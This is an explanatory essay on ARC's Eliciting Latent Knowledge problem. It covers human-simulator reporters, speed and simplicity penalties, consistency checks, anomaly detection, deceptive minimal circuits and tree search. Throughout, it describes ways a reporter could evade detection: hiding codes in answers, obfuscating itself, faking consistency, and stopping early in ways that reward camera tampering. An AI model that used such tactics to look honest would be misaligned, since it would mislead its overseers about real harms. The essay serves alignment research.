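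The hybrid answers wrongly when the cause is absent from the human model. Christiano and colleagues describe an attack that exploits a fact about transistors to corrupt the camera's memory. It happens under conditions that look innocuous to a person, through physics that no human understands. The translator looks for the diamond in the predictor's account of the room and reports that the diamond is gone, without having to explain the attack. The hybrid finds no cause it recognises, so it reasons like a person who has no grounds for suspicion and answers "yes" because the footage shows a diamond.

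Operator labels don't correct this. If a human operator did set off the transistor attack, it was probably by accident, and the operator would be as surprised as the observer. A reporter that had learned to predict operators' answers could keep doing so and still miss the theft. Christiano and colleagues concede that such an accident is not the most likely explanation of the footage, and that the true one might be worse. For example, someone might have assassinated the operator, and a more intelligent AI might now be making the decisions.

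A simplicity penalty helps only when the translator is shorter than the hybrid. Suppose the human model takes 10,000 bits and recognising each of the hundred flaws takes 200, so that the hybrid takes 30,000. The hybrid is then longer than a translator of 20,000 bits but much shorter than one of a million bits, the size needed to store the largest Life patterns. Trainers could lengthen the hybrid by adding more kinds of cause, but at 200 bits each, they would need more than 4,950 kinds in total to make it longer than the million-bit translator. People would have to understand all of these causes, and the longer list might not make the hybrid much slower.

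Christiano and colleagues thought honesty was unlikely to be exactly the best policy under a speed penalty. They would have settled for a partial success, in which the best reporter contains a translator somewhere inside because translation saves time. This would be enough because they saw finding any task that calls for direct translation as the hardest part of the problem. The hybrid contains a translation of the witness, but it falls short even of this partial success. Someone who extracted the translation could use it to find out that the break-in used vulnerability 9, but not where the diamond is.

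### The predictor's state as a random seed

The hybrid's answers depend on variables that the video doesn't show, which undermines a natural way of detecting simulators. An ordinary simulator gives the same answer whenever the footage is the same, so some entrants in ARC's prize contest suggested rewarding reporters whose answers change with the predictor's hidden state.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample that needs no witness. The reporter works out what a person would believe after watching the video, then uses the predictor's state as a random seed, a string of digits that determines the outcome of a random draw. It picks one of the worlds the person considers possible, weighted by how likely the person thinks each one is, and answers as though that world were real. In the SmartVault example with invented numbers, the viewer was 98% sure that the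 diamond was there. For about 2% of the predictor's states, this reporter would answer that the diamond was gone, but those states would have no particular connection with the ones in which it was actually gone.

Random draws add little complexity or computation to simulation, so where simulation is much simpler and faster than translation, simulation with a random seed is too. A reporter could also combine the two tricks, reading the witness when it recognises the cause and using the hidden state as a seed when it doesn't. In the transistor case, its answers would vary with the hidden state but still be unrelated to the diamond.

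A stricter proposal was to reward the reporter for being useful to a second AI, which might, for example, use the reporter's answers to guess the predictor's internal activations. Random-looking answers contain information about the seed, but a second AI with limited computing power may be unable to recover the seed from them. The reporter can make this easier by agreeing on a code with the second AI, which it can send by varying its wording or by answering arbitrarily where the human is unsure. Entrants tried to block such codes by allowing only a few answers and requiring them to be consistent with one another.

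The Alignment Research Center replied that a reporter could still hide information in its answers about facts the footage doesn't settle, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. Trainers could leave out such irrelevant questions. But when a person thinks tampering is plausible, the footage also leaves many relevant facts unsettled, including whether tampering took place. The reporter could then use its answer to that question as part of the code. It isn't obvious that an efficient code of this kind exists. The judges counted its existence as a substantive extra assumption and gave prizes to proposals in this group that had dealt with the simpler codes.

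Other entrants wanted to search the reporter itself for signs of a human model, for instance by testing how easily it could be adapted to predict human behaviour. The counterexample is a simulator that a person or the training process has obfuscated, so that it gives the same answers but is hard to adapt to anything else. Obfuscation could hide even the hybrid, which might otherwise seem easy to catch this way because it still does most of its reasoning in human terms. But obfuscation takes extra computation, and the hybrid in the illustration can become only about 3.3 times slower before the translator overtakes it. With a much larger predictor, the hybrid could slow down far more before being overtaken.

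### Searches that leave no witness

A predictor might also forecast the footage correctly without identifying the cause. Christiano considers this possibility in the Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* (2022), and his best example comes from number theory.

If n is prime, then aⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by n, for any whole number a. The Fermat test checks whether this holds for a chosen value of a. Sutherland gives small examples in his lecture notes. For n = 91 and a = 2, the remainder is 37 instead of 2, so 91 isn't prime. The number 341, which is 11 × 31, passes with a = 2 but fails with a = 3, where the remainder is 168.

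A failed Fermat test proves that n has factors but doesn't reveal them. *Primality Testing* applies a version of the test to a 47-digit number and gets the proof almost instantly, while finding the two factors takes up to a few seconds. Unlike the test, the search for factors leaves a witness, because anyone can multiply the factors to confirm the result.

Some composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every choice of a. The smallest is 561, or 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because subtracting 1 from each of its prime factors gives 2, 10 and 16, which all happen to divide 560. A prime passes because it has no smaller factors to cause a failure. The result is the same in both cases, and the test's calculation doesn't show which of these two different mechanisms produced it.

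Suppose someone wants a large prime with a further property that is rare among primes but common among composites. They generate numbers until one has the property and passes the test. They may well end up with a Carmichael number and never find out. Christiano worries that an AI could choose actions in the same way, trying one after another until the predictor forecasts good footage, when the predictor's calculation doesn't distinguish an intact vault from a tampered camera.

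In that case, the translator has nothing to reuse. With the earlier figures, it would need up to 10^15 steps to find the cause, while a simulator could give the human's answer in 10^9. Hard questions would therefore favour the simulator over the translator. If no efficient method of telling the mechanisms apart existed, gradient descent couldn't produce a reporter that gave honest answers, however generously the loss rewarded them.

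One reader objected that this is a capability failure, since an AI can't deliberately tamper with a camera by a method it doesn't know about. Christiano replied that the AI doesn't need to know about the method. An AI that runs the Fermat test can correctly predict that a Carmichael number will pass, so a search for numbers that pass can find one. He conceded that one could say this isn't an alignment failure, because in some sense the predictor doesn't know whether the camera is showing the truth. But he was reluctant to rely on that argument while "knowledge" remained so vague, since the AI could still end up disempowering people.

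### What the primality example establishes

Christiano does not claim that predictors work like this, and he calls the situation extremely weird. Primes also aren't a true example of mechanisms that no one can tell apart, because better tests exist. *Uncertainty can be Better than Certainty* (Brent, 2010) discusses a test that Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena found in 2002. It determines whether a number is prime without randomness, in a time that grows only as a power of the number's length. It doesn't have to find the factors, so a reporter can sometimes distinguish two mechanisms without a witness.

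Christiano said he knew of no case in which two clearly distinct mechanisms produce the same output and no efficient way to tell them apart is known. ARC's "plan A" at the time was to show that no such case exists. Christiano put the chance that some formal version of this claim is both true and sufficient to rule out sensor tampering at about 20%. It would be a striking claim about every possible calculation, and the lack of a counterexample is weak evidence for it when nobody has defined "distinct mechanism" precisely.

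Even if a good test always exists, it may be hard to find. People knew the Fermat test for many years before they had a reliable fast alternative, and there is no obvious way to derive the alternative from the Fermat test automatically. Christiano wanted a procedure that could do so using advice shorter than the Fermat test, perhaps a list of which parts to randomise. Such a procedure would suggest, though not prove, that learning to tell the mechanisms apart needn't be harder than learning to predict. One of the two might still be much easier to learn by gradient descent.

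The claim mattered to the Alignment Research Center (ARC) because of the method it was developing. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes using training episodes without tampering to find the normal reason why the predicted footage shows a diamond, then testing whether the same reason applies to a new episode. This could in principle catch the transistor attack without anyone recognising the cause, since they would only have to establish that the usual one was missing. But the method depends on the predictor's calculation differing detectably between the two cases, and in the Fermat test it does not.

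If some mechanisms are indistinguishable, one option Christiano considered is to make the sensors so hard to fool that doing the job properly is easier. A reader suggested putting a security tag inside the diamond that holds a secret code and uses a laser to prove continually that it still has the code. A thief would have to extract the code or reroute the signal between two frames of a high-speed camera. This protects the sensor with a witness, a proof that the camera can check with little computation and an attacker can't easily produce. It is less clear how to do the same for anything more complicated than a diamond.

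The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) later work concentrates on a different calculation. *Competing with sampling* considers a detector that estimates how likely a model's output is to be catastrophic, and aims to average this estimate over all the inputs the model might receive. Random sampling is very slow when catastrophes are rare. If one input in a billion leads to a catastrophe, a million samples will miss it 99.9% of the time. For one simple type of network, the multilayer perceptron, ARC has an algorithm that uses the weights to estimate the average output over random inputs more efficiently than sampling does. *Competing with sampling* also lists the difficulty that a model smarter than the detector could find catastrophic outputs that the detector rates as safe. Better averaging doesn't remove this difficulty by itself, since it could accurately average the detector's mistakes.

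*Returning to ARC* describes a similar limit for monitoring and control. Even people optimistic about these methods typically expect them to fail once humans who can't trust the advice they get are unable to recognise malicious behaviour even when someone points it out. Vulnerability 9 is within that limit because an observer who hears the operator's plan can follow how it works, but the transistor attack is beyond it. *Returning to ARC* does not estimate when AI systems will reach this point, but considers it plausible that all such methods will fail before AI is broadly superhuman.

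## A reporter that searches for the quickest acceptable answer

A penalty on running time can produce a reporter that searches, as the predictor does, because searching for a way to answer early may save more time than the search takes. The answers the reporter gives then depend on what counted as acceptable in training.

The speed penalty described earlier counts only the reporter's own steps. Christiano and colleagues also propose penalizing the reporter for whatever part of the predictor's computation it relies on, which should give the direct translator a further advantage.

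### Charging for what comes late

The predictor computes the forecast footage last, because the forecast is its final output. The human simulator needs that footage to work out what a viewer would believe, while the translator needs only the variables that describe the diamond, which the predictor computes on its way to the footage. If a reporter depends on late ("downstream") variables, that is therefore a reason to suspect it is a human simulator.

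The reporter chooses which of the predictor's internal values to read, and the proposed penalty counts all the computation that went into them. This resembles attaching a question-answering module to every layer of a neural network and preferring the modules that branch off early. The penalty also counts the reporter's own computation, because otherwise the reporter could avoid the penalty by reading only the predictor's inputs and rederiving everything else.

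The sample code combines the two penalties into one, the reporter's running time. It gives the reporter the early footage, the actions and the random numbers the predictor used to draw its sample, but none of the predictor's results. The reporter has to recompute any later variable it uses, so its running time includes that work.

In one of Christiano and colleagues' examples, a robber puts up a fake screen and steals the diamond, and long afterwards the screen rips. Suppose, with invented figures, that the theft happens at minute 10, the screen rips at minute 50, and each minute takes a billion steps to simulate. The translator can answer "no, the diamond is gone" after 10 billion steps. The simulator needs 50 billion steps to give the same answer, because it has to reach the rip to determine whether a viewer will find out.

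### Stopping early

However, a reporter can decide how far to read as it goes. It can follow the predictor's computation from the beginning and answer once the likely gain in accuracy from reading further no longer justifies the extra computation. It can also look for an argument that the answer is already settled, for instance by running a coarse simulation, which sometimes gives the answer with enough confidence.

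Such a search can save computation even if it rarely succeeds. If the rest of the computation takes 50 billion steps and the search finds an argument one time in a thousand, the search saves computation on average as long as it takes fewer than 50 million steps per question. With a predictor a million times larger, that limit is a million times higher.

We want the reporter to answer "yes" early only when it finds an argument that the diamond will be safe. Christiano and colleagues point out that it can stop sooner by accepting an argument that *either* the diamond will be safe *or* a person will believe it is. Anything that proves the first claim also proves the either-or claim. In training, people's beliefs are correct, so the looser rule gives the same answers.

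The looser rule only has to save time somewhere in the training set. For example, the camera might freeze at minute 3 on a picture of the diamond, with nobody noticing and nobody touching the diamond during the remaining 57 minutes. The looser rule gives an answer at minute 3, while the translator may have to read to the end because a thief could still turn up. Both answer "yes", the label is "yes", and the looser rule saves 57 billion steps. To remove such episodes, trainers would first have to notice the frozen picture.

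In the next case, a robber tampers perfectly with the camera before deciding whether to steal the diamond, and will take it only if nobody can find out. When the camera starts replaying old footage, it isn't yet clear whether there will be a theft, but it is clear that no viewer will believe there was one. The reporters behave as follows, with invented times.

| Reporter | Stops at | Steps | Answer |
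|---|---|---|---|
| Looser rule | minute 5, when the camera is fooled | 5 billion | "yes, it's there" |
| Translator | minute 40, when the robber takes the diamond | 40 billion | "no" |
| Ordinary simulator | minute 60, when the footage ends | 60 billion | "yes, it's there" |

The vault can do the tampering itself, without a robber. If this reporter answers "yes" only after tampering, a planner that searches for approved plans favors plans that tamper first.

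The early-stopping reporter still does a lot of honest translation, because it often has to establish that the diamond really is safe. This is the partial success that Christiano and colleagues would have settled for. If trainers knew the reporter's shortcuts in advance, they could look for a translator that scores well in combination with them, then keep only the translator. But the shortcuts probably depend on details of the predictor, the people and the data. Christiano and colleagues suggest learning them through imitative generalization, which searches for information that helps people do a task well instead of training an opaque model to do it. They estimate a less than 50% chance that the penalties can be improved enough for a typical bad reporter to contain a translator.

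### Restricting what the reporter can read

Several entrants in the ELK prize contest tried to limit the reporter's access to the predictor in other ways. Some penalised the reporter according to how many of the predictor's variables it read. Others trained a second model to reconstruct the footage from those variables, and penalised the reporter if the reconstruction succeeded. The Alignment Research Center found that both penalties have the same weakness as the downstream penalty when the reporter chooses what to read as it goes along. For some inputs, the reporter can determine what a person will believe from fewer or less revealing variables than it needs to determine what is true.

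One could instead fix in advance which variables the reporter sees for each question. That works if the predictor stores each kind of fact in a predictable place, as the Game of Life predictor does. But a predictor might store a list of sentences in an internal language, and the position of "the diamond is gone" could depend on which other sentences it added first. Showing the reporter a random selection of variables doesn't obviously help either, because if simulation needs far fewer variables than translation, nearly every selection that permits translation may also permit simulation.

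Another proposal was to compress the predictor's state so that it can still answer people's questions but no longer reveals the footage. A bad compressor could run the human simulator first and encode only its conclusions, which takes less space than honest compression because it drops everything that has no meaning to a person. But the obvious way to do this requires listing every possible world, and the Alignment Research Center conceded that the proposal does make the task harder for a bad reporter. The center expected the best compressor to translate in some places and imitate people in others.

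### Comparing answers across many inputs

Every penalty so far applies to one answer at a time. Christiano and colleagues also consider running the same predictor on many inputs and looking for patterns in the reporter's answers. Suppose tampering occurs in two nearly identical episodes, but a person could see it in only one. A reporter that mentions tampering only in that episode is probably simulating a person.

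In their worked example, which is subtler, a robber will steal the diamond unless the vault intervenes. Over some range of inputs, the vault has a 1% chance of stopping the robber and a 1% chance of tampering with the camera so that nothing seems to have happened, so the diamond has about a 2% chance of looking safe.

Now let X be an innocuous-looking property of the actions, such as repeatedly accessing one location in memory. This can corrupt neighbouring locations and so help to disable the camera. The predictor accounts for this and assigns a 49% probability to tampering given X. A person can notice X but doesn't see why it matters, so they still assign 1%. Given X, the probability that the diamond will look safe is therefore about 50% according to the predictor and 2% according to the person.

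The translator reports the predictor's probabilities, under which tampering and a successful defence are independent. The simulator starts from the predictor's 50% chance of safe-looking footage and then reasons as the person would. The person considers tampering and a successful defence equally likely explanations for such footage, so the simulator assigns each half of that 50%, or 25%. Either explanation is enough on its own, so the person hardly ever believes both.

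| Given X | Tampering | Diamond safe | Both | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translator | 49% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Simulator | 25% | 25% | 0.5% | 6% |

(The 0.5% for the simulator is the paper's figure. Multiplying through in the same way as for the other two gives nearer 0.25%, which makes the pattern slightly stronger.)

The simulator's answers therefore contain a strong negative correlation that comes from the person's reasoning, not from the vault. In a real vault, the two events might exclude each other to some extent, for example because the vault has the resources for only one of them, but the simulator's correlation would still be more negative than the translator's. When people overestimate the chance that the diamond will look safe, the correlation that identifies the simulator is positive instead. The check therefore has to establish which way people are wrong.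 It can do this by asking the reporter the same four questions on many random inputs: is X true, was there tampering, is the diamond safe, and does it look safe?

### Faking consistency

A reporter can pass this check without translating if it searches for the correlations that would reveal it is simulating a human. It starts with the human simulator's beliefs about the current input. It then looks for sets of three properties where the first is true of the input and simulation would produce a suspicious correlation between the other two. For each set, it shifts its answers against that correlation while keeping them compatible with the footage. It repeats this until the lower penalty for inconsistency makes up for answering less like a human.

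Nearly all of this work takes place in the human model, so the compute it needs doesn't grow with the size of the predictor. The exception is finding out which way people are wrong about the consequences of X. The obvious method is to run the predictor on several inputs that have property X, but with a huge predictor this might take more compute than translating.

With a model of intermediate size, this takes little compute. Christiano and colleagues suppose that the human model has size N, the intermediate model 2N and the predictor 10^12 × N. Where the intermediate model's answers differ from people's, the model's are probably right. For example, running the intermediate model a thousand times, at 2N of compute per run, takes 2,000N. A translator that has to process only a millionth of the predictor takes 1,000,000N, or 500 times as much.

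A reader of ARC's report objected that an intermediate model so close to the human one might capture memory corruption but miss attacks that only the full predictor captures. On those attacks, the cheat would fail the check and the translator would do better. The reply was that the most suspicious correlations come from the largest disagreements between people and the predictor, and that the intermediate model would probably catch most of these. The time the cheat saves can make up for a few failures. But this depends on a guess about how the disagreements are distributed. A predictor a trillion times the size of the human model might well have many large disagreements with people that a model of size 2N can't detect.

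Christiano and colleagues find some encouragement in complexity theory, where a weak verifier questions a powerful prover who may lie. A lone prover can work out the most convincing reply using memory polynomial in the length of the problem, so it can't prove anything that would take more memory than that to verify. Two provers who can't communicate must each give answers that fit the other's without knowing what the verifier asked the other, and in general they can't work out such answers even in exponential time. Honesty is therefore the best strategy on a much wider class of problems. A reporter that answers each input separately, without knowing which other inputs the checker will compare it with, resembles the two provers.

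The resemblance is imperfect because the verifier in the theory has a test that provably catches liars, while the check on a reporter depends on human beliefs, some of which are wrong. The cheat can even look more consistent than the translator by adding correlations in whichever direction is rewarded. Christiano and colleagues had very little idea whether this problem was fatal. They suspected that some way to cheat always exists, because otherwise consistency alone would determine the truth, and people seem to need other grounds, such as simplicity, to choose among consistent stories. They also called their argument far from watertight and thought that some check might give the translator a large advantage.

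On short notice, they would commission hard questions, train many reporters with various combinations of these penalties, and distrust any plan for which even one reporter reports tampering. A reporter that disagrees with the others by saying something alarming, which a person watching wouldn't have said, is more likely to be reading the predictor. That inference fails if training rewards any of the reporters for being alarming or different.

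### Does the reporter have to want anything?

*Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* argues that the problem with a human simulator is its structure rather than its objective. On its account, a human simulator needn't be trying to please its judges, as words like "cheat" suggest. It works out the answers for itself, in roughly the way people do, and with perfect training data "figure out the answer" is no harder to learn as an objective than "predict what people think". But a reporter that learned to reason for itself from questions people can answer isn't capable of answering harder ones, whatever its objective, while a reporter that reads the predictor can draw on a superhuman model of the world.

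Resemblance to human thought is therefore a poor test of a reporter. A reporter could reason in quite different concepts, answer every training question correctly, and still fail on hard questions because it doesn't use the predictor's information. Penalties based on detecting a human model inside the reporter would miss this failure.

This explains the ordinary simulator well, but it doesn't fully explain the early-stopping reporter, which does read the predictor. In the robber's case, that reporter could find out that the diamond is gone if it kept reading until minute 40. It stops at minute 5 because its stopping rule accepts a belief in place of a fact. The right structure would therefore have to include reading far enough, which a speed penalty discourages.

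### Short programs search, fast programs remember

Whether training produces a searching reporter depends on the balance between the simplicity and speed penalties. The simplicity penalty tends to favour search, because a program that searches can be as short as the Game of Life predictor and still solve difficult problems. The speed penalty tends to count against it, because a program that has already stored the result doesn't spend time testing candidates and rejecting them. The early-stopping reporter is an exception, since it searches because of the speed penalty, and its search replaces something even slower.

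*Musings on the Speed Prior* gives arguments for and against relying on speed. (A prior here is a preference among programs that fit the training data equally well.) If the preference for speed is strong enough, it selects a lookup table that memorises the training data and is useless on anything else. Preventing this requires some preference for short programs too, which again penalises the translator for its length. The essay reports that many extra penalties help the translator more than the simulator, but its author had found none that works without a preference for simplicity, so none is a complete solution if the translator can be arbitrarily longer than the simulator.

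Selecting for speed also favours programs that skip any check that never mattered in training. The essay's example is a box of bouncing spheres that mostly collide with their neighbours during training. The shortest program tests every pair of spheres for a collision. A faster one tests only neighbours, and fails once the spheres mix. The early-stopping reporter fails in the same way when it skips the rest of the predictor's computation. More varied training data would help in both cases. People can easily produce it for the spheres by setting up a box in which they mix, but they can't knowingly label a theft they can't detect.

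### Minimal circuits

In the examples above, nothing inside the reporter has aims of its own. An older worry concerns programs that do. Christiano's *Open question* (2018) describes a search for an algorithm that made good predictions in the past. The search might find a "daemon", a program that chooses its outputs for their consequences and predicts well only because it has realised that good predictors survive. It might later give misleading predictions to achieve another goal.

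Christiano asked whether the *smallest* circuit that solves a problem can be a daemon. A circuit here is a network of logic gates without loops. Each gate adds to the circuit's length and runs once, so the number of gates measures both length and computation. Intuitively, the answer should be no, because a daemon uses some of its gates to work out why it should predict well, and a smaller circuit could leave those out and just predict. This is hard to prove. The natural method would be to show how to shrink any daemon, but no efficient procedure can do this if the daemon is obfuscated.

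One reader offered a counterexample. Suppose a circuit must predict what a person will say after thinking for n steps, for any n up to some limit. The obvious circuit simulates every step and uses a selector to pick out step n. A smaller circuit leaves out the selector and always reads off the last step. If the person decides never to use the extra steps on any question that might be in the training data, the smaller circuit fits the data perfectly. On other questions, the person can use the extra steps to change the answer.

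Evan Hubinger, who had recently worked on the definition of an optimizer used earlier, gave a more general construction in 2019. It makes two assumptions about some set of tasks:

1. The smallest circuit that reaches a given average score on the tasks works by learning a policy for each one and then running it. (A policy is a rule for choosing actions.)
2. On at least one of the tasks, the policy it learns is deceptive in some situation.

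We can combine the tasks into a single task that begins by drawing one of the originals at random. A circuit's expected score on the combined task is its average score on the originals, so the same circuits reach the required score and the same one is smallest. By the second assumption, that circuit sometimes runs a deceptive policy, so the smallest solution to this single task is deceptive.

With enough tasks, the smallest circuit would learn instead of storing a policy for each one, because storage grows with the number of tasks and a learning procedure doesn't. If, for illustration, each stored policy took 1,000 gates and a circuit that could learn any of them took a million, the learning circuit would be smaller once there were more than 1,000 tasks. Hubinger's example is a set of tasks of the form "classify this image according to this training data", which people solve by machine learning.

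Critics replied that good heuristics written directly into the circuit might still beat learning. Hubinger answered that this seems unlikely for some large families of problems, such as finding the minimum of any convex (bowl-shaped) function, where a method like gradient descent is hard to improve on. Another reply was that the proof never uses the meaning of "deceptive", so it works for any property a policy might have. It shows only that a question about sets of tasks is equivalent to a question about single tasks. The conclusion depends entirely on the two assumptions, and the construction gives no independent evidence for the second.

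The intuition fails because a penalty on gates makes the whole procedure small, including the learning, but doesn't make the procedure look for the smallest policy. *Musings on the Speed Prior* applies the same reasoning to running time: the fastest search for an algorithm tends to find whichever one is easiest to reach, probably a short one. If a reporter searches internally for a method of answering, a speed penalty on the reporter can therefore select the shortest method, which may be the human simulator. The essay's counterargument is that a preference for simplicity may not carry over to the internal search any better, because the simplest search needn't judge simplicity by the same standard.

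It is also unclear how far any of this applies to trained networks. Gradient descent usually trains a network of fixed size and running time, and it favours small weights rather than few gates. One reader of *Musings on the Speed Prior* argued that the most important prior is how likely a circuit is to be present in the network's random initial weights.

### Counting gates instead of time

Circuit size is still attractive for ELK because it has a built-in balance between running time and length. A penalty that combines the two needs a weight to balance them, and nobody knows the right one. *Musings on the Speed Prior* finds no particular reason why the built-in balance should or shouldn't favour the translator.

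In 2022, Hubinger and Kate Woolverton combined circuit size with a consistency check and a repaired version of the penalty for fitting many predictors. They expected little from the consistency check, because a bad reporter could imitate people wherever people know the answer and invent a consistent world for everything else. But inventing that world takes extra gates, so the check can only help the translator.

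The repair was needed because the earlier penalty has a loophole that adds less to the reporter's size than memorising the predictor would. That penalty is the reporter's size plus the difference in size between the real predictor and the smallest one that fits the reporter. A simulator can memorise only the predictor's size and output garbage for any smaller predictor. The smallest predictor that fits is then as large as the real one, so the difference is zero.

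Suppose the predictor has 1,000 gates, 100 of which model people. The simulator has 800 gates, the translator has 1,500, and the size check takes 10.

| Reporter | Size alone | Earlier penalty | Repaired penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translator | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Simulator | 800 | 1,700 | 1,700 |
| Simulator with size check | 810 | 810 | 1,710 |

The repaired penalty measures how much more information someone would need to identify the real predictor, given that it works with the reporter. Hubinger and Woolverton call this the circuit distillation prior. The translator's dictionary works only with the real predictor, so no more information is needed. The simulator depends only on the part of the predictor that models people, which leaves 900 gates unspecified. Knowing the predictor's size as well hardly narrows down the possibilities, since an enormous number of circuits have 1,000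 gates.

A simulator could also check individual gates of the predictor against a stored list, but each check takes at least one gate and saves only one. To do better, it would need a test that uses fewer gates than the predictor has but still identifies the whole predictor, which would mean inferring most of the predictor from a small part of it. The test also couldn't be a shorter program than the predictor. If it were, "find the smallest circuit that passes this test" would be a shorter description of the same predictor, and Hubinger and Woolverton assume that training has already found the shortest. They can't rule out such a test, but think these conditions make one unlikely.

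The translator's extra allowance is at most the number of gates in the predictor that don't model people. In the illustration, the simulator would be preferred to a translator of more than 1,700 gates. A translator smaller than the predictor may leave some of the predictor unspecified too, because a smaller substitute could compute a person's answers and translate them back into the predictor's terms. The translator is still preferred if translating back takes about as many gates as translating.

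This limit is much less severe for circuits than for programs. The Game of Life predictor is a short program, which is why the earlier penalty helped the translator so little. As a circuit, it must repeat the rules for every cell at every step, so it is far larger than a translator that checks only the cells of one pattern.

Hubinger and Woolverton did not say exactly how to calculate the charge in practice, but they suggested starting by measuring how hard it is to train a copy of the predictor given only the reporter. Their condition for success is close to the bound Christiano hoped to prove on the translator's complexity. If that bound holds for circuit size, and its term for the human model is no larger than the simulator, the repaired penalty should favour the translator, or at worst leave the translator and simulator tied.

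## A predictor that plans with an inner model

Searching over possible calculations can help a predictor, because training rewards accurate forecasts and some calculations lead to better forecasts than others. Christiano and colleagues imagine the predictor doing these calculations in a "cognitive scratchspace", which could literally be pen and paper or an external calculator. The predictor uses its inner model to compare sequences of steps it could take there, then carries out the one with the lowest expected loss.

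A predictor might also plan on behalf of whoever is in the footage. To forecast a contest between the vault and a skilled thief, it has to work out what each would do, which it can do by trying out moves in a model of the room. Christiano and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a predictor models future copies of itself choosing their own plans, and they say this is in effect a tree search.

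### How a tree search works

A tree search first expands the current situation, which means listing the available options and using the inner model to work out where each one leads. It expands the resulting situations in the same way until it reaches a fixed depth, then evaluates each situation at that depth, called a leaf, by giving it a score. It passes these scores back up the tree, taking the highest wherever the vault chooses and the lowest wherever the thief does.

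Suppose the vault can lock the door or sound the alarm, the thief has two replies to each, and the score is the chance that the diamond stays put. If the vault locks the door, the replies lead to scores of 0.7 and 0.6, so locking is worth 0.6. If it sounds the alarm, the first reply leads to 0.3, so the alarm is worth at most 0.3 and the search can skip the second reply. Skipping branches that can't affect the choice is called pruning, and alpha-beta search prunes in this way.

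The search stops once it has established that locking is better, so it never computes exactly how bad the alarm is. The predictor may therefore contain no answer to a question about the exact value of a rejected plan.

### Where the belief is

If the owner asks whether the diamond will be safe, the answer could come from several parts of the search.

The inner model contains the present state of the room and general beliefs, such as that a power surge freezes the camera. A translator needs a dictionary for the model's variables, which it can learn once if the variables keep the same meaning across inputs. But the model doesn't contain the consequences of a plan until something runs the plan through it, so a translator that read only the model would have to do the planning itself.

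The state at the end of the chosen line is the predictor's belief about what will happen if both sides act as expected. The same dictionary can translate this state because the inner model produced it. If the predictor has overwritten the state but kept the moves, the translator can replay the moves to recover it.

The backed-up value takes almost no time to read, but it is a single number. A value of 0.6 doesn't show how the thief might succeed, and the translator also has to account for what the number measures. In the contest it is the chance that the diamond stays, but on the scratchspace it is the expected quality of the forecast, which can be excellent whether or not the diamond is there. Christiano and colleagues note that a more realistic planner might use a trained model to estimate the values of situations or suggest moves. Each model can have latent knowledge of its own, though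 they don't think this changes the basic picture.

Refuted branches contain the reasons for the forecast. The thief may avoid the skylight because a guard would see him, but the guard sees him only in a branch that the thief doesn't choose. Overseers might well want to ask about such branches. In ARC's longer-term plan for using ELK to guide an AI's choices, people ask conditional questions, such as how they would answer a question next week if the AI took one action now and another later. Christiano and colleagues aren't sure it is reasonable to ask this of a predictor. They find it plausible only because any system that plans far ahead has to consider such possibilities at least implicitly. In practice, such a system would probably use rules of thumb to predict some features of a branch without working it out in detail, which leaves less for a translator to read.

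### A million leaves and a line of six steps

Suppose the vault and the thief alternate, with three turns each and ten options per turn. The tree has 1,000,000 leaves, and the chosen line has six steps.

Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore showed in 1975 how far pruning can reduce the work. With w options at every turn and a depth of d, any search that establishes the exact value at the top must examine at least

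w^⌊d/2⌋ + w^⌈d/2⌉ − 1

leaves, where the brackets mean rounding down and rounding up. Here that is 10^3 + 10^3 − 1, or 1,999.

Each of the two large terms counts the leaves needed to prove one claim. To show that the vault can do at least this well, the search must check one good move at each of the vault's turns and every possible reply by the thief, for a total of 1,000 leaves. To show that the vault can't do better, it must check every possible move by the vault and one good reply to each, for another 1,000. The two sets share only the leaf at the end of the chosen line.

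To compare the reporters, let one unit be the computation needed to run one line of six moves through the inner model and score the result. Suppose that translating a result into human terms takes 50 units, and that working out what a viewer would believe takes the simulator 300 units. The table includes only the reporter's own computation.

| Question | What the predictor has kept | Translator | Simulator |
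|---|---|---|---|
| Is the diamond there at the end of the forecast? | The final state | 50 | 300 |
| The same | Only the six moves | 51 | 300 |
| Would the vault's plan work whatever the thief did? | The backed-up value | 50 | 300 |
| The same | Only the best moves | 1,050 | 300 |
| How safe is the diamond if both sides play their best? | Only the best moves | 2,049 | 300 |

A speed penalty favours the translator in the top three rows and the simulator in the other two. The predictor did the same search in every row, so the result depends on whether it kept the conclusion or the translator has to establish it again.

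Proving that the vault's plan has a weakness can take much less computation than proving that it has none. One line in which the thief gets the diamond is enough to prove a weakness, and a translator that finds this line in the predictor's state needs only 51 units. To prove that the plan has no weakness, the translator needs all 1,000 lines. A speed penalty might therefore produce a reporter that looks for a stored failure and answers "safe" if it finds none. This method is reliable only if the predictor always stores the failures it discovers.

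The difference grows as the predictor looks further ahead. With one more turn for each side, the chosen line grows from six steps to eight, while the minimal tree grows from 1,999 leaves to 19,999. A viewer who considers three options and looks four moves ahead needs as few as 17 leaves, however far ahead the predictor looks. Trainers could include contests in which a short look ahead gives the wrong answer, but they would need some way to label those contests.

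### How much evidence the search leaves behind

Game-playing programs give some idea of how close real searches come to this minimum. Plaat, Schaeffer and colleagues measured this in strong chess, checkers and Othello programs in *Nearly Optimal Minimax Tree Search?* (1994). Each program first searched normally and stored the best move at every position. The researchers then deleted the other results and ran the search again. Because the second search tried the best move first at each position, it covered only the minimal tree.

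A translator could do the same if the predictor had kept its best moves. Otherwise it would have to find the refutations itself, and with the worst possible ordering it would examine all 1,000,000 leaves. Good programs order their moves much better. When the search of a position could stop early, the first move tried was enough to stop it more than 90–95% of the time at positions searched deeply. Near the leaves, this fell to roughly 90%, or 75% for the Othello program. Plaat and colleagues also cite four chess programs that came within factors of 1.2 to 2.2 of the minimum. If those factors held for the vault, a translator with equally good move ordering would examine up to about 2,400 to 4,400 leaves.

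The minimum of 1,999 holds only if different sequences of moves never lead to the same situation. In chess they often do, and recognising repeated positions made the minimal tree about four times smaller at a depth of nine moves. A similar reduction in the vault would give about 500 leaves, still more than the simulator's 300 units.

An even smaller proof may exist, because a search normally stops at the first refutation it finds, and another might have needed fewer leaves. In chess, a series of checks that wins the queen leaves the opponent few replies to consider, while a small positional advantage can take a much larger tree to establish. But Plaat and colleagues found it infeasible to compute the smallest proof except at trivial depths, and looking for it would also take too much computation for a translator under a speed penalty.

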